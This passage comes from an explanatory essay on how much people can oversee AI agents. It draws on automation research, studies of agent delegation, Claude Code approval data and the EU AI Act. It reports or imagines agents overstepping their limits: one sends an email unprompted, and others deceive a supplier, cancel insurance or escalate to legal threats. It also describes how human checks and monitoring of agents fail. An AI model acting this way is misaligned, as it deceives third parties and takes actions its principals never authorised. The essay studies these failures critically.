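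Mills linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei favoured letting AI take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, and said society would need time to adapt. He also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions than AI would.

Executives at rival companies defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reported for Newsweek.

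Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposed letting AI govern society, however efficient it might be, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He had mixed views on letting AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought this could save many lives but might sometimes need limits. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

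Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). It is fair to judge every company in the dispute by this standard, including Anthropic, because a statement in favour of human control is very easy to make. What a product lets its users refuse, stop or reverse is better evidence than such a statement.

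The executives' stated positions differ less than the headlines suggest. They all reject rule by AI, and their companies all sell systems that take over more and more work. The harder cases are tasks that also involve governing people. A program that decides benefit claims from start to finish does a clerk's job, but to a claimant like Maya it also exercises the power of the state.

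## What changes when a system acts instead of advising

Unlike Maya, who never chose the program that decided her benefit claim, a family can choose how much to leave to its household agent. What the family has to trust changes when the agent acts instead of advising.

Suppose a family in Britain asks an agent to bring down its energy bill. An agent that only advises might list cheaper tariffs, and a wrong price on the list does no harm until somebody signs a contract. An agent that acts can go wrong in more ways. It might lie in the family's name, telling the supplier that someone at home is seriously ill to get a hardship discount. It might cancel the boiler insurance, which nobody had mentioned. Or it might immediately sign up for a good tariff with a £200 exit fee, when most people would have asked first.

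The family still needs the agent to be accurate, but it now also depends on the agent to choose suitable methods, stay within its scope and judge when to ask. A good record of giving advice is weak evidence that the agent will do these things well, because acting is a new task.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have graded the steps between advice and action since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and described ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the levels for automation in general, roughly as follows.

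| Level | What the computer does | The household agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The family handles every bill |
| 2–3 | Offers options, or narrows them to a few | Lists the bills it could pay this week |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Suggests paying the gas bill today |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Pays after a tap on "approve" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Pays at six o'clock unless someone stops it |
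| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Pays and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | Pays and answers questions about it |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to | Pays and reports what it classes as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Pays, and nobody hears of it |

An agent that "pays alone" could be at any level from 6 to 10, and the level matters when a forged invoice arrives. At level 6 the family can stop the payment, and at level 7 they can ring the bank the same day. At level 9 they will hear about the payment only if the agent decides it is worth reporting, which an agent fooled by the forgery probably won't.

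Parasuraman and colleagues also thought a single level of automation was too crude for a whole system. They divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function can have its own level. The household agent could collect every bill and flag the unusual ones unaided, recommend which to pay, and leave a person to send the money. Autopay, by contrast, automates only the last function. Someone using the agent would have to trust its reading of the bills, while someone using autopay mostly has to trust the bank's payment system.

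They wanted designers to choose levels of automation by first considering the effects on people, including workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, someone who reads payment notices instead of paying the bills may no longer know, after a year, what a normal gas bill looks like.

The ten levels became far better known than these refinements, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them. One weakness of a single scale is that more automation does not always mean less human control. A family whose agent pays without approval, under a £100 limit enforced by the bank, may have more control than one that approves every payment late at night with no limit.

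### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Newer scales describe agents that plan their own work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to the user:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
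3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge.
4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off, but cannot steer it.

A household agent would reach level 4 if it paid the usual bills without asking, but sought approval before paying a new supplier or an amount above £500. An agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy, so someone who approves every bill is not an "approver" in this sense.

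Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A bank could use the most capable model available and still make it get approval before every payment. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on its tools. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The family can therefore limit the harm from a mistake either by making the agent get approval more often or by removing its access to the savings account.

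The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", where a person consults the AI. In the newer scale, "consultant" is level 3 and refers to the user, whom the agent consults. A contract that promised "level 3 autonomy" would therefore need to name the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

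Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. A new tool or setting would require a renewal. Testers would find an agent's level by first having it work without human help, then adding more help each round until it reached a set success rate. This procedure could confuse autonomy with competence, which Feng and colleagues try to keep separate. An agent that paid a third of its bills wrongly would fail the first round and so would not count as level 5, even if it acted entirely alone.

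Their hardest open question is how a level 4 agent can recognise which actions are consequential, since a family cannot list them all in advance.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when somebody should check an action before it happens. Let *e* be the probability that the action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Let *r* be the share of that loss that someone can undo afterwards. A check costs *c*, mostly in time, and catches a share *d* of the errors. On average the check prevents a loss of *e* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *r*), so it pays for itself when

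*e* · *d* · *L* · (1 − *r*) > *c*.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, the family notices half of those errors, and checking a payment takes 50p worth of somebody's time.

| Payment | Loss if wrong | Share recoverable | Average saving from a check | Worth 50p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone bill | £40 | 90% | £0.02 | No |
| Bank transfer that nobody can reverse | £5,000 | 0% | £25 | Yes |

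With these figures, a check is worth making when the unrecoverable loss is more than £100, which is 50p divided by 0.01 × 0.5. If 90% of a payment is recoverable, the payment must be more than £1,000 to justify a check. If one in ten invoices from unknown firms is wrong, the threshold for unrecoverable loss on those invoices drops to £10.

The recoverable share is easy to overestimate, because people can only reclaim money they notice is missing. This does not change the answer for the phone bill, since a check would save only 20p on average even if the family never got anything back. But the family does need some way of noticing errors later. Suppose it looks through the bank statement once a month, which takes £1.50 worth of time and covers 15 payments of £40. If 1% of payments are wrong, and the family spots half of the errors and recovers £36 for each one it spots, the monthly review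 recovers £2.70 on average. Reviewing recoverable payments together afterwards can therefore be worthwhile even when approving them one by one is not.

The loss may also be much larger than the payment. If an £800 rent payment goes to the wrong account, the family could lose its flat, even if the bank returns the money a month later. A checker can also stop a correct payment by mistake, and any resulting late fee belongs in the cost of the check. The model treats *d* as fixed, although people tend to catch fewer errors as they get used to a system that is usually right.

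An agent that decides for itself when to ask must make the same calculation, but it has to estimate the quantities. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes estimating them with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI models' answers to the same request. Gu sorted the requests into 30 types and calculated how often each model won on each type and how often people called a tie. When a new request belongs to a type with many ties, the system treats it as risky and asks the user a question or has a second model audit the work. When ties are rare, it goes ahead.

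Knowing the type of request improved predictions of which answer people would prefer, but Gu did not test the method on users who were delegating tasks. Ties are also a doubtful measure of risk, because two excellent answers can tie as easily as two confusing ones. At best, ties help estimate *e*. "Move all our savings to this account" is a clear request that might produce few ties, but the agent should still ask before acting, because *L* is large and *r* may be zero.

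### Delegation regret

*Assistant or Actor?*, published in July 2026, tested how people react when an agent does different kinds of work. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. All had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They gave it five everyday tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

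| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. In a milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file during the scheduling task without mentioning it.

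"Without authorisation" needs qualifying, because the task was to draft *and send* an email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review, since "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Evidently, people can tell an agent to do something and still expect to check it first. They are used to this check because most email programs keep the text on the screen until someone presses "send".

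The checking model explains part of this. A student can ignore a bad schedule but can't unsend an email to a professor, so the recoverable share for the email is close to zero. But the model originally counted only mistakes, and the students also objected to emails that had none. It fits their objections better if "wrong" includes anything the user would have changed. If a student would alter three emails in ten, a 50p check becomes worthwhile once the potential loss exceeds about £3.30, rather than £100, and few people would value their standing with a professor at less than £3.30.

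The researchers attribute the reaction to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, not to high stakes, because the assignment check had the highest stakes of the five tasks and produced no such reaction. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. They classed the assignment task as irreversible too, but there the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it. The comparison therefore supports a simpler explanation, that students wanted to be asked when the agent itself took the final step.

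The study has other limitations. The email had the lowest success rating, so lower trust may partly reflect a worse result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account, so the students may have been calmer than they would have been writing to a real professor. They also used a version of OpenClaw that sends without a preview. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews, and an agent with them might have scored no worse on email than on the other tasks.

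### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger group, 289 American adults who had used AI before, about imagined agents. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. People rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to all (4).

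The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Personal finance fell in between at 2.07, but opinion was divided, with people willing to hand over the entire task in 17% of answers and none of it in nearly 19%. Over all the tasks, people chose to hand over the entire task in only 15% of answers. People trusted an AI agent less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43).

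Trust in the agent was clearly associated with the wish to delegate. Each extra point of trust went with about half a point more automation, after the researchers controlled for other differences. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the same task or expected savings, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Worry about privacy made no measurable difference after controlling for the other factors. All these answers came from one questionnaire, so they cannot show whether trust makes people delegate or whether people who want to be rid of a task persuade themselves to trust the agent.

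The survey appears to conflict with the OpenClaw study. Communication was the area where people most often wanted the AI system to do everything (25% of answers), yet the students reacted worst to an email. The survey question was about how much of the *work* an AI system should do, which may explain the difference. Someone can want an agent to write, address and send a message and still expect to see it before it goes out. Communication also covers more than emails to professors, and respondents were imagining an agent whose mistakes they had never seen.

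Their written comments support this reading to some extent. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI system does much of the work and a person keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". But only 8.8% of the comments explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. The students, who were asked about this directly and had used a real agent, agreed strongly that they would prefer to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5). People may not think to ask for an approval step until a system has acted without one. If so, a developer who relied on customers' first requests would leave the step out.

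Of the survey's respondents, 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so people who know less about it may draw their limits elsewhere. Still, both studies suggest that a single setting for the whole agent is not precise enough. The OpenClaw researchers propose separate permissions for each type of action, as on a phone, so that an agent could always ask before sending an email but never before searching files. They also warn that people faced with too many settings may allow everything or forbid everything.

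### When agents delegate to other agents

A family's permissions cover the agent it knows, but that agent may pass work to others. Suppose a household agent is disputing a £900 energy bill. It hires an agent that specialises in disputes, which hires another to fetch the meter readings. The family may not know that the agent reading its meter data, at the end of this delegation chain, exists.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes rules for such chains. It warns that instructions can drift as they pass from one agent to the next, because each agent has a "zone of indifference", a range of requests that it carries out without scrutiny. The family says "get this bill reduced", the household agent says "dispute the bill", and the specialist threatens the supplier with legal action. No single step looks forbidden, but the family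 may not have wanted a legal fight over £900. The paper proposes that agents recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous and either question it or ask a person.

**Authority** should shrink each time an agent passes on part of a job, with the agent granting only the permissions that part needs. The meter-reading agent could read one year of data from one account but would have no access to the bank. If criminals took it over, they could learn when the family is at home but could not empty the family's bank account. For risky work, permissions would last only as long as the task, and the system would cancel them along the whole chain if an agent began to behave suspiciously.

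**Monitoring** is harder, because the household agent has no contract with the meter-reading agent and may be unable to observe it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report back up the chain. The household agent would then check the specialist's own work and its ability to supervise others, which an outside body could certify. A signature proves who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true, so the family would be trusting the specialist and the certifier instead of the meter-reading agent.

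They also want agents to delegate only work whose result somebody can verify, and to split up anything else until each piece can be checked. This works for a meter reading, which can be compared with the meter, but it is less clear how to split "reach a fair settlement" into pieces that a program could check. Checking every piece may also miss a fault in the whole, and the researchers acknowledge that a criminal could divide a harmful job into parts that look harmless.

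Accountability would follow the chain of contracts. If the meter-reading agent made a costly error, the household agent would hold the specialist responsible, and the specialist would seek compensation from the agent it hired. To keep responsibility from being diluted along a long chain, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from the person at the top. An agent has no money of its own, so accepting liability means something only if a solvent firm or an insurer backs it. Whether an agent can bind anyone is a legal question.

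The paper reports no experiments, so it does not measure how often signed reports would be wrong, how much the checking would cost, or whether the rules would hold up against agents built to cheat. Developers also could not use the scheme with existing protocols as they are. According to Tomašev and colleagues, A2A, a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks, accepts work as complete without verifying it. AP2, a payment protocol, lets a user sign a mandate that caps what an agent may spend, but it cannot check that the work was done properly before payment or recover the money afterward.

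Their rules for reversible work resemble the checking model. If a step fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent if the step is reversible, but must stop or call a person if it is irreversible and important. The researchers recognise that these calls can become too frequent. A family whose agents stop twenty times a day to ask for fresh authority, over steps taken by agents it has never heard of, may soon approve every request without reading it.

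## Why human checking weakens as systems do more

People may approve requests without reading them because nearly every request is harmless and reading takes time they need for something else. Engineers met this problem in chemical plants and cockpits decades before households had software agents. As a machine improves, its errors become rare, so the person checking it pays less attention and loses practice. The remaining errors are often ones the designers did not foresee, which are hard for anyone to handle.

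### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer handles normal running and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers may automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, sometimes with little thought about how a person will manage them.

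Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots back and forth. After a long spell of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice again. Yet he has to take over just when the plant is behaving oddly and he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire that knowledge. The same could happen in Ana's family, since she paid the bills herself for years but her children will have grown up with the agent doing it.

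Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Someone answering an alarm doesn't have time to do that. Ana is in the same position if she gets a message at work saying that the builder has changed banks and asking whether to pay £1,400 to the new account.

Watching an automatic system for faults is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms work better, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the household agent topped up the current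 account from savings every month, the balance would look normal until the savings ran out, even if a supplier was overcharging the family.

The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a firm installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't follow the calculations as they happen, so he can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That is too strong for work that is easier to check than to do, such as copying an amount from an invoice, but it is closer to the truth when the agent has negotiated a settlement with an energy supplier and Ana has to say whether the terms are fair.

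One of her remedies is to have operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. Her final irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Ana could stay in practice by paying the bills herself every sixth month, but she probably got the agent to avoid that work.

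### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency, in this research, means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. It appears when people are also doing other tasks that compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

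Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Ana makes an error of omission if she misses a forged invoice because the agent did not flag it, and an error of commission if she stops a genuine payment because the agent wrongly flagged it as fraud. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

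If people miss failures because their attention is divided, "complacency" can be an unfair word for it. Suppose a person has two tasks, one that goes wrong once in 20 times and another that goes wrong once in 500. She has good reason to watch the first more closely, and she will miss some failures of the second even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could.

The effect also varies between settings. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on whether drivers of partially automated cars look away from the road more when the system is on, and on whether it changes their mental workload. Some experiments found that drivers looked away much more.

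### Taking over after a breakdown

Pooled results from 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation support Bainbridge's account. Most of the experiments had students do simulated tasks. While the automation worked, performance was generally better with more of it (average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation tended to do worse (correlation of −0.34 across the nine experiments that tested this).

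The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the two correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. The second figure is uncertain because there were so few experiments and not all of them included a breakdown. If the pattern holds for the household agent, the family will lose more of its ability to take over when the agent starts deciding which bills to pay than when it starts flagging unusual ones.

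Slides hosted by NASA describe the same trade-off and suggest that showing people what the automation is doing can make the failures less severe while keeping the benefits. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. The correlations are also based on rankings, so they show the direction of the effect but not how much worse people perform after a breakdown.

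### Fewer errors per action, more errors in total

Weaker checking may not matter if the system has improved enough. Suppose the household agent starts with bills and later also handles emails, bookings and refunds. It makes fewer mistakes than before, but the family catches a much smaller share of them. These are invented figures:

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
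| Error rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Errors made | 10 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 5% |
| Errors let through | 5 | 19 |
| Errors let through per 1,000 actions | 5 | 1.9 |

Each action is now less than half as risky, but the family suffers nearly four times as many errors. If the family still caught half of the agent's errors, 10 would get through instead of 19, so the decline in checking accounts for nine of them. If the family catches only 5% of errors, the agent's error rate would have to fall to about 0.05% to bring the number that get through back to five.

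The family may still be better off. If its members did the extra 9,000 tasks by hand and got 1% wrong, they would make 90 mistakes. But the agent's lower error count matters little if one of its 19 errors empties the savings account.

The figures also show why people stop checking. At the same 50p a check, the family's cost of catching each error rises from £100 to £5,000.

### What users of a coding agent approve

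Some of the best data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Newer users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

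Manual approval was the default setting at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they disliked. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people would stop a dangerous one, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

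Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop is a difference between groups of testers. Those who reached 50 requests may have included more of the fastest clickers, as well as people whose attention had worn out.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where approving the command did no harm. Developers with their own files at risk might take more care. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, and an agent that stops less often is more attractive to customers. Even if developers at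 work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss well over half.

By Anthropic's count, the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been independent of the automated check's. Adding a person behind an automated check may therefore protect less than the person's own catch rate suggests.

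### Lost oversight or a move to monitoring

These figures could mean that people stop supervising an agent once they get used to it. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that new users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can supervise well without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

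People approved 97% of single actions but rejected 39% of plans, which fits this explanation. So does the estimate in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who seemed expert in a task gave the agent more to do with each instruction than novices did, and their sessions succeeded more often. They may delegate more because they know what to ask for and can recognise a bad result.

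A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error. Interruptions are an equally rough measure of supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. If the same shares hold for these users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The uninterrupted turns may have needed no intervention, but counting interruptions can't show how many mistakes people missed.

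Monitoring also runs into the limits that Bainbridge described. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, short enough for anyone to watch. The longest, about one in a thousand, had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch an uneventful screen for that long. Today's experienced users mostly learned to program by writing code themselves, so they may rely on skills that people who start with an agent will not develop.

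The evidence is strong enough to conclude that approving every step gave these users little protection, and that they lost little when they stopped. It does not show that monitoring protects them better. To test that, researchers would need to plant a mistake in the agent's work while it runs unattended and record how many users notice in time.

Approving whole plans instead of individual steps makes most sense when people can undo mistakes. Suppose Ana approves a plan to pay the builder, and the agent sends the money to an account number from a forged email. The plan was sound, but the money is gone before she can interrupt. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample from its wider business customers were irreversible, but that is still 8,000 in every million. The company recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. A family could likewise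 keep requiring its approval for large transfers to new accounts, which would be rare enough for it to read each request.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including programs that assess people's creditworthiness or decide whether they qualify for public benefits. An agent that only pays a family's bills would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

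The people assigned to oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each is difficult in a way that research on automation would predict.

| What overseers must be able to do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Attention fades when faults are rare |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness does not prevent it |
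| Interpret the output correctly | A plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | They need the time and skill to reach their own view |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Some work has no safe place to stop |

The last difficulty is that stopping a system partway through a task can itself cause harm. Bainbridge noted that an operator can't simply shut down an aircraft in flight. Similarly, if a person halts an agent after it has cancelled one home insurance policy but before it has bought the next, the house is left uninsured.

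Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, who inherits the problems that the designers could not solve. A benefits officer who reviews a program's refusals may see hundreds of correct ones before a case like Maya's, in which the program does the arithmetic correctly but uses the wrong method. The officer may also take the blame for missing the error.

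For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Member states or the Union can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Two people can still miss most errors if both are poor at the task. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, two people working independently would catch about 25%.

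None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new schedule covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

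Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A useful standard for oversight would have to include a way to measure whether overseers catch errors, because staff with training, a clear screen and a stop button could still miss most of them.

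## Trust in systems that work unnoticed in the surroundings

People often don't know that an ambient system is there. A guest in a house with automatic heating may notice only that the room is warm, whereas an official who reviews a computer program's decisions to refuse benefits knows that the program exists.

### How ambient systems remove decisions

Most ambient systems sense, profile, anticipate and adjust. Suppose the family installs a heating system with sensors that register who is in each room (sensing). Software searches weeks of readings for patterns and finds that the lodger usually gets home at six (profiling). It predicts that he will want a warm room at six today (anticipating) and turns on his radiator at half past five (adjusting).

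| Step | What the lodger does with an ordinary heater | What happens in the ambient house |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Chooses whether to tell the family he is in | A sensor registers him as he enters |
| Profiling | Describes his habits, if he wants to | Software infers them |
| Anticipating | Works out when he will want heat | Software predicts it |
| Adjusting | Turns the dial and notices if nothing happens | The room is warm before he arrives |

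An ordinary heater gives the lodger several chances to ask whether he wants to depend on someone else, and for what, but the ambient system removes them. He has confidence in the heating, in Luhmann's sense, but he never chose to trust it. He doesn't trust it in Nguyen's sense either, because that requires him to have stopped questioning it, and he never had a reason to question it. A manufacturer that treated uninterrupted use as a sign of trust would be counting people who don't know they are using the system.

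Removing decisions is also what makes the system useful, since few families would want to approve every change to every radiator.

### From Weiser to the dark scenarios

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described computers that work unnoticed in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991). He thought the most profound technologies disappear because people use them without noticing, just as they read a street sign without noticing that they are reading. In his best-known example, an alarm clock senses that a woman called Sal is about to wake and asks her, "coffee?" The clock anticipates what she might want, but it understands only "yes" and "no", and Sal still decides whether to have coffee. Weiser also warned that rooms full of linked sensors could make earlier totalitarian states look like anarchy, and hoped that encryption would help prevent this.

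The electronics company Philips proposed the term "ambient intelligence" in 1999 for surroundings that recognise people and adapt to them. According to Brey's *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (2006), the European Union made it the leading theme of its information technology research for 2002 to 2006, with 3.7 billion euros available.

*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), a set of stories commissioned by an EU advisory group, describes a man called Dimitrios who wears a device that answers his calls in a copy of his voice. He meant to update his original settings but never did. When his wife rings during his coffee break, the device talks to her as Dimitrios and tries to get her to wait, then decides that the call is urgent enough to disturb him. Dimitrios chose to use the device, but his wife may not know that she is talking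 to it.

The 35 experts behind the stories concluded that people would accept ambient intelligence only under certain conditions, including that it be "controllable by ordinary people", with the off-switch within reach. This condition is hard to apply in another of their stories, where a central system lowers the top speed of every motor vehicle when pollution in a city passes a threshold. An off-switch in each car would defeat the purpose, so control by ordinary people would have to mean something like a vote on the threshold.

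Two years later, the advisory group repeated the condition in *ISTAG in FP6* (Aarts, Bourlard and colleagues, 2003). It also expected that people might not know they were interacting with a system, and an off-switch is little help to someone who doesn't know the system is on. The group preferred systems that say "I think you will need this" to ones that ask for instructions, whereas Sal's clock asked first.

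The European project SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) produced stories in which things go wrong. *Dark scenarios* (2010), a chapter in a book edited by David Wright and colleagues, explains that the team checked whether each technology was probable and whether the press had reported similar events. In one story, Maruja, an estate agent, is giving a presentation when an advertisement for a sex-related product appears on the big screen. She never regains her train of thought. Software writes the minutes from the sound alone, so her boss reads that the presentation was poor but does not learn why, and she will probably lose her bonus.

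Maruja also walks through a park in a blouse that belongs to her friend Claire. Thieves read the radio tag in the blouse, find Claire's details in a shop's database and break into her flat, thinking she is out. But Claire is at home, and they punch her. She had no chance to object to the tag being read, because she wasn't in the park.

Stories like these can't show how likely an outcome is. The burglary depends on what its source calls an unlucky coincidence, and the optimistic stories of 2001 came from a group arguing for research funding. The story of the minutes is more useful because it requires no criminals, only an incomplete record and a reader who assumes it is complete.

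### Control gained and control lost

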